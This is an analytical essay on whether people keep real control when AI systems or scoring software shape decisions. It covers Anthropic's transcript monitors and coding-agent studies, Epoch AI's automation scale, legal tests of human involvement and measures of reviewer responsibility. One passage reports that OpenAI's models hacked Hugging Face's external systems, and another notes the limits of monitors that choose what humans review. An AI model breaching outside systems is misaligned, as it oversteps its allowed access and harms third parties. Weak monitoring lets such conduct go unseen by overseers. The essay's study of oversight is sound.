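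A second monitor checks transcripts, the records of what agents did, after the event. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to people, or about one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. Dividing the 50 cases by the billion decisions would not give a rate of human review, because one transcript may contain many decisions.

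So the monitors check everything before execution, while people see a tiny selection afterwards. Whether people are still in control depends mostly on their rule-level authority, meaning whether they choose what the monitors look for and change it when it fails. The 50 cases help only a little with this because the monitors selected them. People can find false alarms by reading these cases, but to find what the monitors miss, they would need to read some unflagged transcripts.

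### Who decides in a coding session

Counting actions doesn't show who made the choices behind them. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic tried to count the choices directly. It studied about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A model read each session and listed every meaningful decision. It classed each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Averaged across sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

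In Tan's terms, most planning decisions dominate the execution decisions that follow them. A user who has decided the goal and what counts as success has also determined much of what Claude can choose, so the 20% doesn't mean that users had little control. But planning and execution aren't clearly separated. Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, even though it determines the options for almost everything written afterwards.

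The averages also treat all decisions alike. A user who makes seven small planning decisions and leaves three important ones to Claude gets the same 70% as a user who makes seven important ones and leaves three small ones. And if the model credits the user with the decision when Claude proposes a plan and the user accepts it with a single word, the 70% may include some of the routine approvals that make formal authority poor evidence of control.

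Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took between the user's messages. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around 10 actions per user message on average, sometimes more than 100. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about 8 actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. These groups aren't opposite ends of one scale, because one is defined by execution and the other by planning, but the difference is in the expected direction. When Claude does more of the planning, the user also has fewer chances to intervene.

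Longer chains of actions do not necessarily mean that the user has lost control, however. Users whom the model rated as novices at their task set off about 5 actions with each message, and experts about 12. By Anthropic's strictest measure of success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. An expert can say precisely what she wants and recognize a bad result, so she can let the model do more between messages with less risk.

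Factors other than expertise explain part of the difference in actions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point scale of expertise came with only 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% from the lowest level to the highest, whereas without the adjustment the number of actions more than doubles.

All these results depend on how accurately a model classified the transcripts. Its labels agreed with those of a stronger reference model in most sessions and were related to independent usage data in the expected ways. But Anthropic acknowledges that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how often the attributions are wrong. Anthropic also could not see what happened to the work afterward, such as whether anyone used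 the code.

The study covered only interactive sessions, which is a more important limit for the question of control. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. No person is present in those sessions to make decisions as the work proceeds. The 70% and 20% are therefore averages for the sessions in which people had the best chance to take part, and people's share would probably be smaller across all use of Claude Code.

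### What it means to "lead"

The word "leads" in Anthropic's September 2026 post comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Epoch AI similarly divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0 people don't use AI for the task, at 1 AI is marginal, at 2 it assists, and at 5 it does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

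Anthropic's result depends on the difference between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the AI "collaborates" by doing "large chunks under close human direction", while the human "still makes calls and stitches things together". At level 4 the AI "leads" by "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

Mint reports that Anthropic found Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above on Anthropic's index, and none of the measured work was at level 5. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and based it on internal work records, including Slack messages.

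Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and according to Business Today the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective." If Anthropic rated both months the same way, a constant bias would distort the 26% more than the direction of change. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is also hard to explain by bias alone. But the line between "close human direction" and "a high-level ask" is vague, so a slightly different reading could move a lot of work from one level to the other.

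Even a perfectly accurate rating would measure how much of a task the AI completes, not how much control it has. In the invented fund, one system drafts every letter from a one-line instruction, and the officer corrects and approves the drafts. This system "leads" the drafting but has no influence on who gets a grant. Another system "assists" with the assessment by supplying only the line "income stable", but that line can settle the case.

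The scale also cannot distinguish an approval given after review from one given without it. If a researcher approves everything unread, his tasks will probably still be rated level 4 because he is on record as approving the output, though in practice his work may be much closer to level 5. As the share of work at level 4 grows, there are more approvals to give, and it matters more whether anyone has time to give them properly.

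Some reports blurred the distinction further. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described that work as "driven by" Claude. On Epoch AI's scale, the human mostly "drives" at level 2, and at level 4 the human still makes the request and approves the result.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some support to the more cautious reading. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by helping researchers, according to a summary by Globaia. AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before,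 but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, which is much better than saying nothing. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

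### Who sets the priorities

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition specifies how large the tasks can be but leaves people to choose them. According to OpenAI, its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

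Completing most of a task is different from choosing which tasks to do, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims are compatible. Anthropic's researchers could choose every task and Claude could still lead all of them. OpenAI's intern could also count as "leading" on Epoch AI's scale whenever it completed most of a task from a short request.

OpenAI's usage data provide some evidence about priorities. Using Epoch AI's framework, OpenAI sorted its coding agents' work into phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Help Net Security reports that agent use grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained rare. This is consistent with Claude Code, where users made most of the planning decisions.

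However, people who do the planning themselves can still lose some control over it. They choose the next experiment in light of the last one, and OpenAI lists analysing results among the phases of agent work. A research director who reads only an agent's account of fifty experiments is in much the same position as the officer with her one-line summary. OpenAI's statement that people judge which results to pursue doesn't show how often they could find a reason to disagree with the agent's account.

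OpenAI's power to pause is easier to verify, because the company has used it. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after it found that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This use of rule-level authority is much stronger evidence of control than a statement that people hold it. But the pause came after the break-in and could not undo it.

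## Where the law draws the line

A company that pauses its own training runs has clearly used its authority. The evidence is weaker in most disputes about who decided, but courts and regulators still have to settle them because the answer can determine who must explain a refused loan, who is responsible for a failed company, and whether a rejected applicant can insist that a person look at her case. Some legal tests depend on how regularly decisions follow someone else's output, and others on how well a person reviewed that output or whether it helped cause the result.

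### Decisions that nearly always follow

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

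Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If that was right, OQ, a loan applicant who was refused after SCHUFA scored her, could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal because the decision was the lender's, and the lender couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it.

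In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A credit agency may therefore produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

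This reasoning does not depend on what the bank's employees did with the file, and it concerns only what happens to people with low scores. Suppose the officer in the invented hardship fund refuses 97 of the 100 shortlisted applicants whom the system did not recommend, but pays only 120 of the 200 it did. For applicants without a recommendation, the score may well play a determining role, because they have almost no chance of being paid. Her agreement rate, the share of reviewed cases in which her decision matches the recommendation, is still only 217 out of 300, or 72%. This makes her look fairly independent because it includes the 80 recommended applicants she refused.

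But a high refusal rate is weak evidence by itself. If the officer also refused 95% of the applicants the system recommended, the recommendation would hardly matter. The CJEU did not need to address this problem because the German court had already found that the score normally determined whether a lender would offer a contract.

The CJEU did not say what share of cases counts as "almost all". Its concern about circumvention was based on a three-party arrangement, in which the agency and the lender could each say the other was responsible. An organization that scores its own applicants cannot shift responsibility this way, so the ruling may not apply to it directly.

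### Directors who do as they are told

UK company law has long dealt with people who control a board without sitting on it. Part 10 of the Companies Act, *A company's directors*, defines a "shadow director" as a person on whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act". A shadow director can owe the company some of the duties of a real director. Witney explains that an outsider does not become one merely because the directors ask him for advice, or because they follow his instructions once or occasionally.

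English judges have disagreed about how obedient a board must be for an outsider to count as a shadow director. Vistra's *The Deverell case* reports that the trial judge in a director disqualification case thought the board had to be subservient, meaning that it "does what it is told" and exercises no substantial judgment of its own. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000). If the directors usually followed the outsider, nobody had to show that they did so without considering the matter, and they could still use their own discretion when he gave no advice. The law firm CMS, in *Shadow directors a wider definition*, summarizes the requirement as real influence over the company's core activities, though not necessarily all its affairs.

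The trial judge had in effect assessed how well the board reviewed its instructions. The Court of Appeal looked instead at how regularly the board followed them. Directors who thought hard about every instruction before complying might have satisfied the trial judge that they were in charge, but their care would not have helped them on appeal.

The Act makes an exception for advice given in a professional capacity. Without it, a lawyer whose clients sensibly followed her advice might become a shadow director of all their companies. As with the patient and the surgeon earlier, the expert may have most of the real authority, but the law does not have to treat her as the one in charge.

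Software can't be a shadow director because the definition requires a person, but the company that supplies it might be. Suppose the imaginary fund is a company and its trustees are the directors. They accept the supplier's proposed threshold every January, and after five Januaries this begins to look like a custom. The threshold also determines who gets considered, which is central to the fund's work. The supplier would answer that it proposed a number as a professional adviser and instructed nobody. A court might well agree, but the answer would be weaker if the contract required the trustees to accept the number.

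### Whether a person really reviewed it

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's version of the GDPR, as amended by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of things like a person's reliability or economic situation. The Act does not otherwise define meaningful involvement.

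The regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), filled in the details in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
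- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The draft applies these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. In the invented fund, an officer who carefully examined 24% of all payments and refusals would have been meaningfully involved only in those decisions. If she checked every case, but only after the fund had told the applicant the result, her involvement would have come too late. The fund also can't count the system's designers as the human involvement, because they did their work long before anyone applied.

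In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, so a person has made the decision. This case is easier than most because the manager can check the lateness against the recorded times, whereas the fund's officer has nothing so definite to use when checking a score for "need".

Organizations can fairly easily write the criteria on authority, training and timing into a job description or procedure. It is harder to establish whether the reviewer assessed the case and took the data into account, and the experiments on deference give reason to doubt that authority and training guarantee this. The draft calls for organizations to keep a record of how the person was involved but leaves open what the record must show.

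This text was apparently still a draft in late 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its list of planned guidance, *Technology*, scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the UK culture department's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the new body still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

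According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions. The code will carry more legal weight, since courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. Until then, organizations that use the five criteria are relying on the regulator's provisional reading of the Act.

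### What depends on the answer

Failing the UK test does not usually make a decision unlawful. But if the decision is significant, the organization must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO described the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

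The rules are stricter for special categories of data, such as health information. Suppose the invented fund's system removes an applicant partly because of what she wrote about her illness. Losing a £900 grant in an emergency would probably count as a significant effect. If no person was meaningfully involved, the fund would need either her explicit consent to the processing behind the whole decision, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. It might be simpler for the fund to have a person review the case properly.

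EU law keeps the prohibition, and fines for breaking it can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because its system automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that the fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025 and that the company has appealed.

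In the Uber decision, the authority found that no person had assessed the cases, so it did not have to decide whether a weak human review would be enough. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a legal commentary on the decision, states that routine approval of a system's recommendations is "unlikely to be sufficient" as a safeguard. That is a plausible reading of the law, but the Uber decision does not establish it.

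### An opportunity to object

The UK's 2025 Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer signs 200 recommendations unread, the decisions would not count as entirely automated, because she could have rejected each one. Under the general test, her signatures would be token gestures, which the ICO's draft excludes.

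For the police and other law enforcement bodies, the amended *Data Protection Act 2018* uses the words "meaningful human involvement" but applies its safeguards only to decisions with an adverse effect. It also lets these bodies withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision afterwards, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

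Under the 2025 Act, ministers may also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare human involvement in certain types of case to be meaningful or not. They could use this power to exclude token reviews explicitly, or to declare a brief look at a score meaningful even though the officer in the example would have no more control than before.

California's privacy regulations use a test close to the British one. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

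The US Supreme Court accepted much less evidence of actual review in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet services. Each quarter, a private non-profit company projects the fund's income and expenses, and the FCC uses these projections to set the payment rate. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, its rules treat the projections as approved. An appeals court had worried that the agency seemed to do so little with the figures.

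The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the private company was subordinate to the FCC because the FCC could revise the company's projections and so kept the power to decide. The three dissenters objected mainly that Congress had handed its taxing power to the agency. The majority's answer concerns formal authority, which makes sense for a constitutional question about who holds a public power, but approval by silence would be poor evidence that the agency had real authority over the figures.

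### Helping to cause the result

Vincent Staub worked as a technician at an Illinois hospital and served in the US Army Reserve. Two of his supervisors resented his military duties and made complaints against him. The human resources executive who fired him in 2004 did not share their hostility, but she relied partly on a complaint from one of them.

A federal appeals court rejected Staub's claim because the executive had looked into the matter herself and had not relied entirely on the supervisors. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). It held that an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor acts with the intent of getting an employee punished and that act is a "proximate cause" (a sufficiently direct cause) of the punishment. The final decision-maker's own judgment does not automatically break the causal link.

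An independent investigation does not by itself protect the employer from liability. If the investigation leads the employer to fire the employee for reasons unrelated to the biased report, the employer is not liable. But the report can still be a cause of the firing if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the firing was entirely justified apart from it.

This rule does not transfer directly to software, which has no hostility to soldiers and no intention to get anyone fired. But its treatment of causes suggests asking whether the decision would be justified without the system's output. Suppose the imaginary fund's officer refuses the applicant whose summary left out the severance payment. Nothing else in the file would justify the refusal, so the summary helped to cause it, however conscientiously she thought about the case.

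*Staub* does not imply that the supervisors made the decision. Several people and systems can contribute to a decision without taking control of it, so a test of contribution is better suited to assigning liability or requiring disclosure than to identifying who decided.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a California federal court, Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates. Workday denies this. In July 2024 the judge let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because he alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

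The EU's AI Act includes a causal test in its definition of high-risk systems. It lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and decisions on essential public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can avoid the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. Examples include systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so one that scores each applicant's need could not qualify for this exception. As National Law Review notes, a system may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

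From 10 December 2026, organizations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, where the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. This duty applies even when a person makes the final decision, but it only requires disclosure. The organization does not have to give that person more time or better evidence.

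### The hardship fund under three tests

The table applies the wording of one test of each kind to five versions of the invented fund, leaving aside which country's law would govern it. In the last version, the officer overrides the system on 50 of the 200 people it recommended and 25 of the 100 it did not. She would have decided another 40 cases differently if she had not seen a recommendation.

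| Illustration | Pattern: does the output play a "determining role"? | Review: was there "meaningful human involvement"? | Cause: was the output "materially influencing" the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system removes 700 people by a measure of need that nobody has examined | Yes | No | Yes |
| The system removes 700 people under the trustees' residence rule | Yes, if one looks only at the outcomes | No, but the trustees made the decision | No, the officer would have refused them anyway |
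| The officer signs 200 recommendations unread | Yes | No | Yes |
| The officer reads every file and would have chosen the same 200 people alone | Yes, on the outcomes | Yes | No |
| The officer reads every file, departs from 75 recommendations, and the others sway her in 40 cases | Probably not | Yes | Yes, in 40 cases |

The tests lead to the same conclusion about the unexamined measure of need and the unread signatures, but to different conclusions about the two careful officers. If the aim is to find real authority, the pattern test is wrong about both officers. It counts the system as decisive in the case where the system changed nothing, and probably doesn't in the case where the system changed 40 results.

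Both officers count as careful under the review test, which is accurate and may be all the law can reasonably require of them. But that test doesn't account for the 40 applicants whose results depended on the recommendation. The causal test does, so it comes closest to the idea of real authority used here. It is also the hardest to apply, because ordinary records don't show what an officer would have decided without the recommendation.

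Under the ICO's draft, a system that applies a simple rule set by a person is not making a decision of its own. An example is a card machine that accepts only the types of payment card a shop chose in advance. The fund's residence rule would probably be treated the same way. A lettings platform that judges people from their rental history, landlords' ratings and behaviour is making a decision, and the fund's need score would probably count as one too.

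### Ordinary software and token reviewers

One objection to a broad causal test is that it covers far too many tools. A spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts contributes to the officer's decision, and so does a search box that finds the applicant's file. Applied literally, the test could require a small charity to treat its calculator as a decision-maker. The charity might then spend its time on paperwork for harmless tools, and applicants would receive so many notices that they stopped reading them.

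Legislators and courts have tried to prevent this with words like "substantially", "directly" and "materially", and with exceptions for routine work. These qualifiers and exceptions help with the calculator but leave harder cases unresolved. A program that sorts files by date seems procedural, yet it can determine who gets a grant if the money runs out before the officer reaches the end of the list. Tan's idea of one decision dominating another is more useful here than the complexity of the software, because simple software can determine what a person gets to decide, while a sophisticated model that corrects the spelling in an officer's letters may have no important effect.

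The opposite danger is that a narrow test lets an organization avoid the law by hiring someone just to click. If the officer in the illustration spends ten seconds on each of her 300 files, she needs 50 minutes a month, while a proper review takes 140 hours. If the test requires only an opportunity to intervene, both kinds of review satisfy the law, and the quicker one saves the fund more than 139 hours of work a month.

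The word "meaningful" in the UK statute is meant to rule out the ten-second review. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO recalls that it had warned against a "token gesture" or "rubber stamp" before Parliament added the word. But the regulator would still have to tell the two officers apart from outside. A policy giving them identical training and authority would not help. Time records would expose the ten-second reviewer, unless she left each file open for half an hour.

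How broad a test should be depends partly on its legal consequences. Australia can use a broad test because an organization that meets it only has to describe what its programs do. A test that broad would not suit the EU's prohibition, since it could outlaw useful tools that leave people in control. The consequences under the UK's general rule lie between these two. An organization that admits to automating a decision can usually go ahead if it provides the safeguards, so it has less incentive to use a token reviewer than it would in the EU. An applicant whom the system wrongly refused may benefit more from a real chance to contest the result than from the sign-off of a reviewer who never read her file.

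## Measuring who decided

A regulator who suspects a reviewer of clicking through cases without reading them will probably start with the reviewer's agreement rate, which is how often the reviewer's decisions match the recommendations. Anyone with the case records can calculate this rate in minutes, but it leaves much uncertain about who made the decisions, as two European government systems illustrate.

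### Officials who rarely disagreed

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A program used 24 pieces of information to choose each person's profile, and a clerk could accept or override the choice. Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to *Poland*, an article from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions.

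They may also have disagreed with it in some of the other 99. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch says overrides were rare mostly because staff lacked time, but also because they feared what supervisors would do if somebody later questioned a decision. An article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the tool could use. The profiling ended in June 2019, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

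The figure may also understate the clerks' influence. During the interview they had to match each answer to a fixed list, such as 22 possible obstacles to returning to work. A clerk who picked an obstacle to get a particular profile would have influenced the computer's result, but the case would still have counted as agreement. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively decided in many areas, while in others its profile was only part of a broader assessment, and the single national rate combines the two.

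Spain's VioGén software estimates the danger to victims of domestic violence. Police officers ask the victim questions, and the software turns her answers into a risk score. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater, and they choose protection measures to match it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an external audit, concludes from the same figure that Spain was leaving the decision to an algorithm.

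That may be true, but the 95% figure doesn't prove it, because officers who questioned every woman carefully and found the scores about right would also have kept most of them. Better evidence comes from a passage on VioGén in the AI Incident Database, which reports that officers raised fewer scores when they felt overworked. An officer's workload doesn't change how much danger a woman is in, so overworked officers presumably kept some scores they would have raised on a quieter day.

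The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that Spain's government had released no comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The 95% figure predates the overhaul, since it describes what police did more than a decade ago.

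### Two offices with the same rate

Suppose two offices each review 300 applications a month and agree with their system 95% of the time. In one, the officers judge each file for themselves, and the system reaches the same answer in 285 cases. In the other, the officers accept whatever appears on the screen, except for 15 recommendations they happen to reverse. Statisticians call this an identification problem because both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of it would not help distinguish them.

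What separates them is the recommendation effect, meaning how much the probability of a decision changes when only the recommendation changes and the case stays the same:

$$P(\text{pay} \mid \text{system recommends payment}) - P(\text{pay} \mid \text{system recommends refusal})$$

Both terms must refer to the same application. Comparing ordinary records means comparing different applicants, which gives a misleading answer. In both offices, officers pay 95% of the applicants the system recommended and 5% of those it didn't, a gap of 90 percentage points. The whole gap comes from differences between the applicants in the first office and from the recommendation in the second.

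| Illustration | Officers who judge the file | Officers who defer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Gap in payment rates in the ordinary records | 90 points | 90 points |
| Chance of paying a sound application if the system recommends payment | 100% | 95% |
| Chance of paying the same application if the system recommends refusal | 100% | 5% |
| Recommendation effect | 0 points | 90 points |

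Real offices will usually fall between these two, and the average can be misleading. If 250 of the 300 files are so clear that no recommendation would change the result, and the effect on the other 50 is 80 points, the average effect is only about 13 points. The trustees would want to know how large the effect is on those 50 files.

Anthropic's count of who made each decision in a coding session has the same limitation as an agreement rate. It attributes each choice to the user or to Claude but doesn't test whether the user would have chosen differently given a different suggestion.

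### The uncertainty that is left

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure that an organization can calculate from its records. They ask how uncertain the outcome still is for someone who already knows the system's output, and divide this by how uncertain it was to begin with. For a person who makes the final choice $X$ after seeing the system's output $Y$, the measure is

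$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

$H$ is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is 0 for an outcome that is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If the output completely determines the decision, nothing is uncertain once the output is known, and the person's responsibility is 0. If the decision is unrelated to the output, responsibility is 1. (Douer and Meyer mean causal responsibility, a person's share in producing the outcome, which is different from her duties or her legal liability.)

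Suppose the officer in the invented hardship fund overrides 5% of the recommendations of each kind. She refuses 10 of the 200 applicants the system recommended and pays 5 of the 100 it did not, so she pays 195 of the 300. A person who knows only that 65% of these applicants get a grant has 0.934 bits of uncertainty about each one. Someone who also knows the recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, or 0.286 bits of uncertainty. The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 0.31. If she overrides 1% of each kind, the ratio is about 0.09.

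The 0.31 is a share of the uncertainty in the officer's decisions, not a share of the cases. It is much higher than her 5% override rate because rare surprises make up a large share of that uncertainty. It is also probably too high. Douer and Meyer's general formula accounts for everything the system contributes, including the information it collects and its analysis, and knowing more about the system can only lower the uncertainty that remains. If a line in the system's summary led the officer to make some of her 15 overrides, the system contributed to those overrides.

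The formula has a more serious flaw, which is that random overrides raise the score.

| Illustration: what the officer does with 300 files | Agreement rate | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and always agrees | 100% | 0 |
| Reverses 15 recommendations for good reasons | 95% | 0.31 |
| Reverses 15 recommendations chosen by lot | 95% | 0.31 |
| Reverses 60 recommendations chosen by lot | 80% | 0.74 |
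| Ignores the system and tosses a coin for each file | about 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the system recommends | 0% | 0 |

The formula uses only the pattern of outputs and decisions, so it cannot distinguish between the two offices either. If a fund set its officer a target for this score, it would give her an incentive to make unpredictable decisions.

Douer and Meyer's main application assumes a rational person who knows how accurate the system is and combines its output with her own information as well as possible. She would never reverse a recommendation at random, and for her the score is a reasonable guide to how much she adds. It can therefore help a designer decide whether a human reviewer could contribute anything. People in an actual office may not meet these assumptions, so a score calculated from their records may not show how much they add.

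### How much people contributed in experiments

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared this ideal with what people do. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, which was taller on average for defective items than for intact ones, and the students accepted or rejected it with help from a red or green light. Douer and Meyer varied the accuracy of the light, which was right about 69% of the time when weak and about 87% when strong. They also varied how much the heights of defective and intact items overlapped, so that one group of inspectors could be right about 69% of the time from the rectangles alone and the other about 87%.

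| Douer and Meyer's first experiment | Ideal responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Weak inspector, weak system | 69% | 77% |
| Weak inspector, strong system | 12% | 46% |
| Strong inspector, weak system | 87% | 85% |
| Strong inspector, strong system | 47% | 60% |

The measured values were close to the ideal ones except when weak inspectors had a strong system. These students overestimated their own ability and contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They also did worse than they would have by copying the light, so their extra influence was harmful.

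In a second experiment, 30 students with weak information used two strong systems. One had the same priorities as the students. The other was set to let almost no defective items through, so it also showed red for 65% of the intact items. With the first system, the students' responsibility was 43%, again far above the ideal of 12%. With the second, it was 85%, compared with an ideal of 73%. People may take back control from an accurate system whose priorities differ from their own. However, the students received feedback after every item, so they could soon see how often a red light was a false alarm, and they didn't have to fill in a form when they disagreed.

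People in the experiments on deference relied too much on bad advice, while these students relied too little on good advice, so a high score can be as concerning as a low one.

A score of zero isn't evidence of carelessness either. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli dairy, where an alert signals that a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Cleaning a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, while a needless inspection costs about 750. Even if the operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the container is empty is 99.775%. Inspecting it would waste 748 shekels on average, and cleaning it without looking would waste 11. The best policy is always to follow the alert, so the operator's responsibility is zero.

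Douer and colleagues then described a case to five people at the dairy in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the man had acted mostly correctly, but the shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed with the supervisor. Douer and colleagues regard this as unjust to an operator who rightly trusted the system. Five people is a small sample, however, and the supervisor argued that the operator could have called him, since in the story the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation compares only two actions, cleaning and a 15-minute inspection. If a one-minute call were a third option, always obeying the alert might no longer be best, and the operator's ideal responsibility might no longer be zero.

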